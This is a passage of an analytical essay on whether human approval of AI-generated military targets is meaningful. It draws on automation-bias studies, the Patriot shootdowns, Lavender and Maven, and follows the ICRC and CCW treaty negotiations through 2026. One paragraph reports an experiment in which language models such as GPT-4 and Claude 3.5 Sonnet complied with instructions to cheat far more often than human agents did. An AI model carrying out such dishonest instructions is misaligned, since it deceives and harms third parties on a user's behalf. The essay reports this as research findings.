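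It is not even clear what the time estimates measure. In two online experiments, Le et al. (2026) led people to believe that they were sharing a task with an artificial agent. The participants said they felt less in control, but their time estimates implied a stronger sense of agency. Adriana Salatino and colleagues reported something similar in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). They asked military cadets to play drone operators and decide whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians were at risk. The cadets said they felt less responsible when an AI advised them, but their time estimates implied more agency in the morally difficult cases.

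So a few dozen milliseconds are weak support for the ICRC's claim that a diffuse link weakens agency. Salatino and colleagues' more useful result is that, in difficult cases, the cadets' decisions shifted with the advice when they worked with an aggressive or a conservative AI rather than without one. Their experiment is closer to a lethal decision than those involving an autopilot or a five-cent reward, although the cadets knew that nobody would die. It doesn't show that the advice made their decisions worse, since a cautious adviser might sometimes stop an officer from doing something terrible. To find out whether approvers exercise judgement, researchers have to observe what they do when the machine is wrong.

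Feelings could still matter indirectly, because people who don't feel responsible may check less carefully or obey orders they should refuse. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* found that orders reduce some people's sense of agency more than others', and suggested that keeping a sense of agency might protect people against wrongful obedience. But few participants disobeyed, so this protective effect remains a guess.

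### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow bad advice. In a 1999 experiment described by Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, participants had to monitor gauges with the help of a computer, and 39 out of 40 followed incorrect advice although they could have checked it. (Mary Cummings is the engineer whose idea of certifying weapons in advance Heller later took up.)

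*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians using unclear visual evidence, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, but participants reversed their judgement in most of these cases and became much less accurate as a result. They had no way of knowing that the robot was guessing, and deferring to an adviser when unsure isn't generally foolish. Still, an officer gives civilians little protection if a random opinion can reverse the officer's decision.

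Soldiers may be better at this than the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

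The cadets switched about half as often as the public (6.5% against 11.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference, but the cadets switched almost twice as often when told that it had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Lauren Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust and think military education may have helped produce it.

That explanation may be right, but a simpler one is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice round they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who know the answer. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, when AI had become far more familiar. They responded sensibly to the claim about testing, but it didn't help them, because the supposedly well-tested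 adviser was no more accurate. An officer at war also has to rely on the army's word that a system works.

Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve (2023)*, an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, supplied the public sample for the West Point comparison. It found that people with very little experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew slightly more trusted it too much. The bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

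More accurate machines can also make the problem worse. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is partly rational, since checking a machine that is nearly always right mostly wastes time. In the ResQu model, the human's share of responsibility likewise shrinks as the machine improves. But when a system is right 99 times out of 100, the human is still needed to catch the one error, and has probably stopped checking by then.

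People sometimes make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine that is right, as the crew of the USS Vincennes seemed to do. Cummings blames the display, which didn't show how fast the airliner was climbing or descending. The crew had to calculate this from readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. If Cummings is right, the crew failed to work out the machine's answer rather than rejecting it.

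### The moral buffer

Besides automation bias, which affects what people believe, Cummings worries about how they regard their own part in a decision. A "moral buffer" is something between people and the consequences of their actions, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that lets them distance themselves morally from what they do. One example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it, but Cummings argues that after it had been right many times, overworked staff might simply follow it and tell themselves that the computer had decided to switch off life support.

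Another example is a program for planning military missions whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. Cummings thought such details could make it easier to forget that the missions killed people. This is plausible, but Cummings had no evidence that planners who saw the dog behaved differently. There was better evidence that distance makes people more willing to harm someone. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, 70% of participants refused to go on giving what they believed were electric shocks when they could see the victim, but only 35% refused when the victim was out of sight. But this effect applies to any remote weapon, including one whose crew chooses every target without a computer's advice.

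The recent experiments in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* test the machine's role more directly. Participants divided money between themselves and someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who used the AI gave away less. People who generally cared more about others were more likely to use it, as were people who held it more responsible for the result. This fits Cummings's idea, because people who care more about others have more use for a buffer. But participants chose whether to involve the AI, so some who used it may have wanted to keep more money anyway.

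Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* by assigning people to delegate. In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and were paid more for reporting higher numbers, up to six cents a roll. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others gave instructions to a machine that reported for them.

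| How participants reported the rolls | Share who chose full honesty |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were almost the same. People cheated more when they didn't have to say exactly how to cheat. The dial exaggerates the difference a little, because anyone who set it even one notch from full accuracy counted as cheating, but the pattern also held for the numbers reported.

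The dial's military counterpart is the confidence level a commander can require before a decision-support system proposes someone as a target. Lowering this threshold produces more targets, and more of them will be innocent, but the commander never has to say "include some civilians". The experiment can't show whether commanders use thresholds in this way. Lying for a few cents is plainly wrong, while attacking an enemy fighter usually isn't, and commanders who set a threshold may just be trying to win a war.

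Nils Köbis and colleagues also tested how people and language models respond to instructions to cheat as much as possible. Human agents complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models complied in about 60% of cases in a tax task and 95% in the dice task. The models, among them GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now out of date, and they refused far more often when the instructions included an explicit prohibition. But if an army replaces staff who might have objected with software that doesn't, it loses people who could have stopped an order before it reached the approver.

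When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they requested no more cheating from machines than from humans in the dice task, and only slightly more in the tax task. The vagueness of the instructions seems to have mattered more than whether a machine carried them out.

### The Patriot crews in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings writes that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, that their displays were confusing and often wrong, and that they admitted lacking training in a very complex system.

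According to the British defence ministry's summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and the aircraft's friendly identification signal was not getting through. The crew believed that the missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

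A minute is much longer than the seven or ten seconds in the West Point experiment, but the crew couldn't do much with it because nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misidentified it. The inquiry also criticised the target profile for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those that Iraq might have had. Someone had made that choice long before the battle, and the crew could neither see nor correct it.

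The crew still exercised agency in a thin sense. They fired to save their own lives, and they could have held fire. But they acted on a false belief that came from the machine, and their training discouraged them from questioning it.

It also matters whether operators have to approve an attack or veto it. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, but only the first requires the human to act before someone is killed. An operator who is confused or distracted will usually spare the target if the system needs approval, but will let the system kill if it fires unless someone vetoes the attack within ten seconds.

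### How long did officers look at Lavender's targets?

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects in the first weeks of the war. They said officers knew that it was wrong in about a tenth of cases, but often spent only about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

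The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it was lawful under international law and the military's own rules. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, think the early accounts of checks lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the way the military used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept.

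Outsiders can't settle this without the military's records. But if the officers' account is accurate, a worse problem than the check's brevity was that it confirmed only that the target was male. If the system wrongly marked a tenth of 37,000 people, that is 3,700 people. The check would save any women among them, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. Spending longer on it would not have helped an officer tell whether a man was a fighter.

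Longer reviews were also feasible. One officer spending twenty seconds on each name could get through all 37,000 in about twenty-six eight-hour days. Twenty officers could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in under eight weeks. An army that chose not to do this would have decided how much care the targets deserved, and it would be misleading to blame the software for that decision.

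If Kahn and colleagues are right, people exercised agency in deciding what level of confidence was good enough, rather than in approving each target. The commanders who made that decision had a real choice with foreseeable results, and can answer for it. But they made it for thousands of people at once, and approving each target was supposed to ensure that someone considered the particular case.

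### Targeting in minutes

The American military's main decision-support system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses AI to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 twenty people using Maven performed about as well as the 2003 Iraq war's cell for urgent targets, which had needed more than two thousand support staff. In the US-Israeli war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, which helped them attack thousands of targets in a short time. Ukraine uses systems such as Delta and Kropyva to gather battlefield data and recommend actions.

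This is good evidence that the systems speed up targeting, but we can learn very little from it about approval. Getting information sooner could give a commander more time to think about each target, or simply more targets. To tell which, we would need to know how long commanders spent on each proposal, how often they rejected one, and why.

Reducing the number of people involved from two thousand to twenty could also help or hurt. Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people tend to feel less responsible in a group. But some of the two thousand were presumably checking each other's work, and a small team has fewer people who might recognise a school or a clinic.

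The article from DKI APCSS notes that fear of China's progress has led the American military to treat speed as a condition of survival, so that hesitation looks like a weakness. It sees the most urgent danger as commanders using the systems as a pretext for giving up responsibility for judgement, which would be the moral buffer at the level of a whole army. This is a warning and not a finding, but an army that sees hesitation as a weakness is unlikely to reward an officer for taking another ten minutes to decide.

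### Agency spread across people and machines

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, has argued that looking only at the moment of approval is a mistake. In a 2021 study of air-defence systems, including the Patriot, Bode and Tom Watts found that decades of automation had left operators with a role that was minimal but impossibly complex. Operators had to judge a specific target within moments, with little understanding of how the system had assessed it. Militaries had come to accept this as normal human control without openly deciding that it was good enough.

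Bode describes agency in such settings as distributed between people and machines. The software determines which people an officer sees, in what order and with what evidence, so it shapes the decision before the officer makes it. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern to a system's whole life cycle, from design onwards. This wider view explains the Patriot case better than an account that starts with the crew, because the people who wrote the broad target profile did as much to bring down the Tornado as the people who fired.

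Calling the machine's part "agency" may be confusing, because a Patriot's computer had no intentions or reasons of its own. It had a great deal of influence, which limited what the crew could do with their own agency. An army that confuses influence with agency might assume that the machine's share of distributed agency can make up for what is missing from the officer's share.

Considering the whole life cycle also doesn't make approval redundant. No designer could have known that a particular Tornado would be flying home at that moment with its identification signal failing, but someone on the spot had at least a chance of finding out.

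### What makes approval more than a formality?

Approvers need enough time to reach their own judgement. The evidence for this is fairly direct, since researchers have found that people under heavy time pressure detect fewer of an AI's errors. The time needed probably varies with the decision. Ten seconds might be enough to confirm that a radar is where it was a minute ago, but far too little to work out whether a man is a fighter.

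Having time to review a proposed target is of little use without independent information. Suppose that a system proposes a hundred targets and ten are wrong. An officer who sees only the system's output and rejects ten at random will, on average, catch one of the mistakes. An officer with a live video feed and a separate intelligence report might also reject ten, but catch eight of the mistakes. Both officers reject 10% of proposals, so an army can't use its rejection rate to show that approval is meaningful. It would have to include known mistakes in exercises and count how many its officers caught.

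The Patriot inquiry, Bode's work and research on automation bias cited by Kahn and colleagues all support the need for independent information. The automation bias research found that the best designs encourage users to verify advice for themselves. Explanations from the machine are a less reliable remedy, because those that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

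The case for training is more mixed. The West Point results are encouraging but may reflect skill at recognising aircraft, and experiments on whether training reduces automation bias have conflicted. The content of the training also matters, since the Patriot crews' training taught them to trust the system. Practice at the underlying task is probably the safest option, because someone who can identify an aircraft unaided can check the machine's identification against their own.

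Making people answerable for their performance also seems to help. In a flight-simulator experiment from 2000 that Cummings describes, participants who had to justify how they had performed made fewer errors of both omission and commission, and did better overall. Armies could easily copy this by asking officers to record why they approved each target without just repeating the machine's output, though after hundreds of targets some officers would no doubt paste in the same reason each time.

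Lastly, approvers have to be free to refuse. The human agents who turned down instructions to cheat show that people will use this freedom even when they lose something by it, but they lost very little. Participants in the obedience experiments could also refuse, and few did with the experimenter standing next to them. An officer may have a commander waiting for targets, a daily quota and a promotion to think about. None of these experiments tested approvers under that kind of pressure, so the evidence that refusal must be a real option is stronger than the evidence about how to make it one. A reasonable first step would be to find out what happened to officers who refused to approve a target.

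## What limits would keep the link close, and have states accepted them?

An army that treats hesitation as a weakness probably won't slow down unless its enemies have to as well. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapon systems that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and restrict the rest. It wouldn't cover decision-support systems, so an officer who approved a computer's targets without looking at them would not be breaking the treaty.

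### What each limit does

The ICRC derives most of its limits from existing law. In its 2025 paper, it argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon system begins when someone activates the system, because that is the last point at which a human can assess whether the attack is lawful. That person must make sure that every strike that might follow would be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it. Nobody can do this if almost anything might happen, so the ICRC wants to reduce the number of possible outcomes. The same limits also tighten the link between the decision and its consequences.

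| Limit | What it tightens |
|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars | Reasons, because there is nearly always a reason to attack them |
| Short duration | Foresight and reasons, because less can change |
| Small area | Foresight, because the user can check more of it |
| Few strikes | Foresight about the total harm, and reasons if the first strike achieves the purpose |
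| No civilians present | Foresight about bystanders |
| Supervision and deactivation | Intention and reasons, if the supervisor sees the target in time |
| Predictability | Foresight, and intention if it stops the weapon attacking the wrong kind of thing |

The law also allows attacks on objects that are military only because of their use, purpose or location, such as a hotel full of troops or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. The ICRC wants to bar autonomous weapon systems from attacking these objects, because an object's status can change between activation and strike, as with the bridge that the tanks had already crossed. A target profile can describe a bridge, but not the fact that tanks are about to cross it.

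The main benefit of limiting a weapon's flight time is that someone has to make a fresh decision before each release. An army could still cover two days with 288 consecutive ten-minute flights, and just as many wrong objects would enter the area as during a single two-day flight. But before each release, the commander could look at the area and wait if there were civilian trucks in it.

A limit on duration also needs a limit on scale, because an army could otherwise release 288 weapons at once over 288 areas on a single decision. The ICRC's legal reason for limiting scale is that the user must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of each strike, unless the strikes belong together, as when several weapons attack the radars of one air-defence system. States have accepted a similar numerical limit in the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which exempts weapons with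 fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to detect and attack a single object.

A rule allowing autonomous weapon systems only where there are no civilians would be stricter than present law, which lets attackers endanger civilians if the expected harm isn't excessive. It would protect the people whose deaths attackers are least likely to foresee, but it wouldn't protect enemy soldiers.

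Supervision is the only one of these limits that can give a human a choice about a particular target after launch. It works only if the supervisor has enough time and information, which the Patriot crews lacked. The ICRC says that if a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require the commander to use another available weapon that reduces the risk to civilians by leaving time to intervene. Weapons that nobody can supervise should destroy or disable themselves once they no longer serve their purpose. In 1907, states agreed to a similar rule requiring certain naval mines to become harmless if those who laid them lost control of them. A landmine that disables itself would spare a farmer who walks through the minefield after the war, but during the war it could still kill a farmer as easily as a soldier.

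The ICRC's position on predictability partly answers the earlier question of whether it is enough to know how often a weapon will go wrong. It doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of a complex swarm from a probability distribution alone. This seems too strict as a general rule, because gunners also know only roughly where their shells will land. The important questions are how widely the possible outcomes vary and whether any would be unacceptable.

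Supervision is the only limit that by itself makes the user choose a particular target, but the other limits can come close when combined. Suppose scouts see one tank in an empty field, and a commander releases a weapon over the field for two minutes with the instruction to attack any tank. The instruction is general, but only one tank fits it, so the commander has chosen that tank about as definitely as a gunner would have. Strict enough limits can therefore answer the objection about agency.

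### Why ban weapons that target people?

If limits can keep the link close when the target is a tank, they can also do so when the targets are people, such as the fighters in the riverbed. The ICRC would still forbid that attack, for both legal and ethical reasons.

The legal reasons are that a person's status can change quickly and subtly. A civilian stealing weapons from a military base is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is private gain. A sensor may not distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France take it as surrender. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds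 that using weapons that can't recognise surrender, particularly in large numbers, could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law forbids.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds two reasons. Armed groups and criminals might get hold of the weapons, and police forces might use them, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort.

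The 2025 paper leaves ethical concerns outside its scope, but the ICRC states them elsewhere. In 2021 it said that autonomous weapon systems in effect replace human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, said that the proposed ban on targeting people rested on "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" as well as on the protection of civilians and of soldiers who can no longer fight. A 2026 ICRC campaign paper also lists the delegation of life-and-death decisions separately from the legal problems.

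If a weapon recognised surrender and injury more reliably than soldiers do, and an army used it only where there were no civilians, most of the legal case for banning that use would disappear. The worry about misuse and the ethical objection would remain, but the ethical objection would have to rest on the idea that dignity requires human agency in each killing. The example of the careful commander at the riverbed gave us reason to doubt that idea.

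The ethical reason also fits the boundary of the proposed ban less well than the legal one. A weapon that attacks tanks will usually kill their crews, and the ICRC would allow this within limits while forbidding the same weapon to attack one soldier on foot. The legal reason explains this difference fairly well, because a tank seldom stops being a lawful target but a person can do so within seconds. If the ethical problem is that nobody considered the victims, though, it applies to the crew as much as to the soldier. The ICRC could reply that the target profile describes a tank and so doesn't reduce anyone to data, but the commander still knows that there are people inside.

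A ban on targeting people would also leave many weapons unregulated, including the Harpy. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports such a ban but stresses that it would not be enough by itself.

### The text of July 2026

States have mainly discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts met for thirty days to formulate "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. Many states wanted to go faster, and according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), 42 of them said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Later that year 156 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution urging the group to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

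The draft report of July 2026 prohibited using these weapons where users couldn't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Paragraph 36 was about human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists its main components:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether the weapon's use is lawful and ethical
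- restrictions on matters such as scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements
- assurance that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

This covers much of the ICRC's list, and the first item partly addresses decisions that many people share. The third keeps the weapon to the instruction that somebody gave it. But a time limit could be ten minutes or two days, and a limit on target types could allow people as targets.

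In August the ICRC called the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. One would have prohibited weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The other would have restricted the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature. Earlier drafts had included this second provision, but the group removed it.

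### What the group adopted in September

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft on 3 September. In the meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said he had deleted a paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. Austria said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Under an earlier version of the group's text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), states were to refrain from making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

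On 4 September, before the group adopted its report, the chair explained on the record how to read its definition of the weapons. In the United Nations transcript, he distinguishes a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that the attack's planners have identified, from a category within which the weapon finds its own targets. Only a weapon used in the second way clearly falls under the definition. This is close to the distinction between intending to hit particular things and intending to hit a kind of thing, so the diplomats seem to have drawn their line where the link to intention weakens. But this may have an odd result. The commander at the riverbed had identified a particular group of forty fighters. If a weapon sent against such a group falls outside the definition, a ban that used the definition might not cover it.

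The group adopted the report by consensus that day. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair said the agreed elements still required control and human judgement and specified how people exercise them, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France listed limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters among the missing elements, which suggests that the third item on Human Rights Watch's list was weakened or removed. The chair's summary does not mention a ban on targeting people.

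The order of the words had changed too. The ICRC had described the July draft as requiring "human judgement and control", but in September several delegations spoke of "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both words. The new order makes it easier to argue that software can supply the control, as long as a person used judgement at some point. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. The second point is reasonable, since the commander over the salt flat didn't have constant control either, but the first would let a state accept the text without changing anything it does.

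Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### What the United States and Russia accept

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which sets the American standard, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows the level to vary with the weapon and the situation, so a gun that shoots down missiles need not meet the same standard as a drone over a town. The directive relies heavily on realistic testing to give commanders confidence in how a weapon will behave. It also requires confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions, and otherwise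 stop or request further input. This is closer to the ICRC's limits than the debate might suggest, but the commander sets the limits and no outside rule restricts how wide they may be. The directive doesn't apply to mines.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. The American approach relies on foresight, which less testing would weaken even if the directive kept the words "appropriate levels of human judgment".

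In the same month, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that would write those words into law, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. That would make the standard harder for a president to remove. But the bill doesn't specify what the judgement would involve, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out.

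In Geneva the United States welcomed the September text, including its paragraphs on control and human judgement, as an explanation of how to comply with existing law. It wanted more work on how that law applies, and it wanted states to share their practices voluntarily.

Russia says international humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons, and it sees no convincing arguments for additional preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It also thinks the weapons have large advantages and could reduce the harm war does. It considers human control important for complying with the law, but would leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state.

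Neither country rejects human control or judgement, but they disagree with the ICRC about whether a treaty should define them. If each state decides for itself, a promise of human control may mean as little as Article 36 feared Britain's did in 2013. Russia's claim about reducing harm deserves an answer based on evidence, but even if it is true, it doesn't show that limits are unnecessary, because a weapon that spares civilians on a ten-minute flight may still kill them if it flies for two days.

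### The conference in November

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The legal news service JURIST reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will draft the instrument before deciding whether to make it binding.

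Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The group can now draft an instrument instead of a list of elements, but the states that have resisted binding rules can do so again in 2028. States may also draft the text differently because they don't know whether it will bind them. A government might accept a strict limit in a voluntary framework but refuse it in a treaty.

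On 3 December the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called on states to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The title puts the ethical reason first. There is also a practical case for such a ban, because states would not have to decide how many minutes or square kilometres of operation are too many. They would still have to decide whether it covered a group of people whom a commander had picked out.

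There are two precedents for such a ban. In 1995 states used this convention to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them. With landmines, states first agreed on restrictions, such as fencing and monitoring minefields. Most of them then decided that these were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty in 1997. A separate treaty doesn't need the consent of every military power, but it doesn't bind states that stay out. Russia and South Africa have already warned against moving the talks on autonomous weapons out of the convention.
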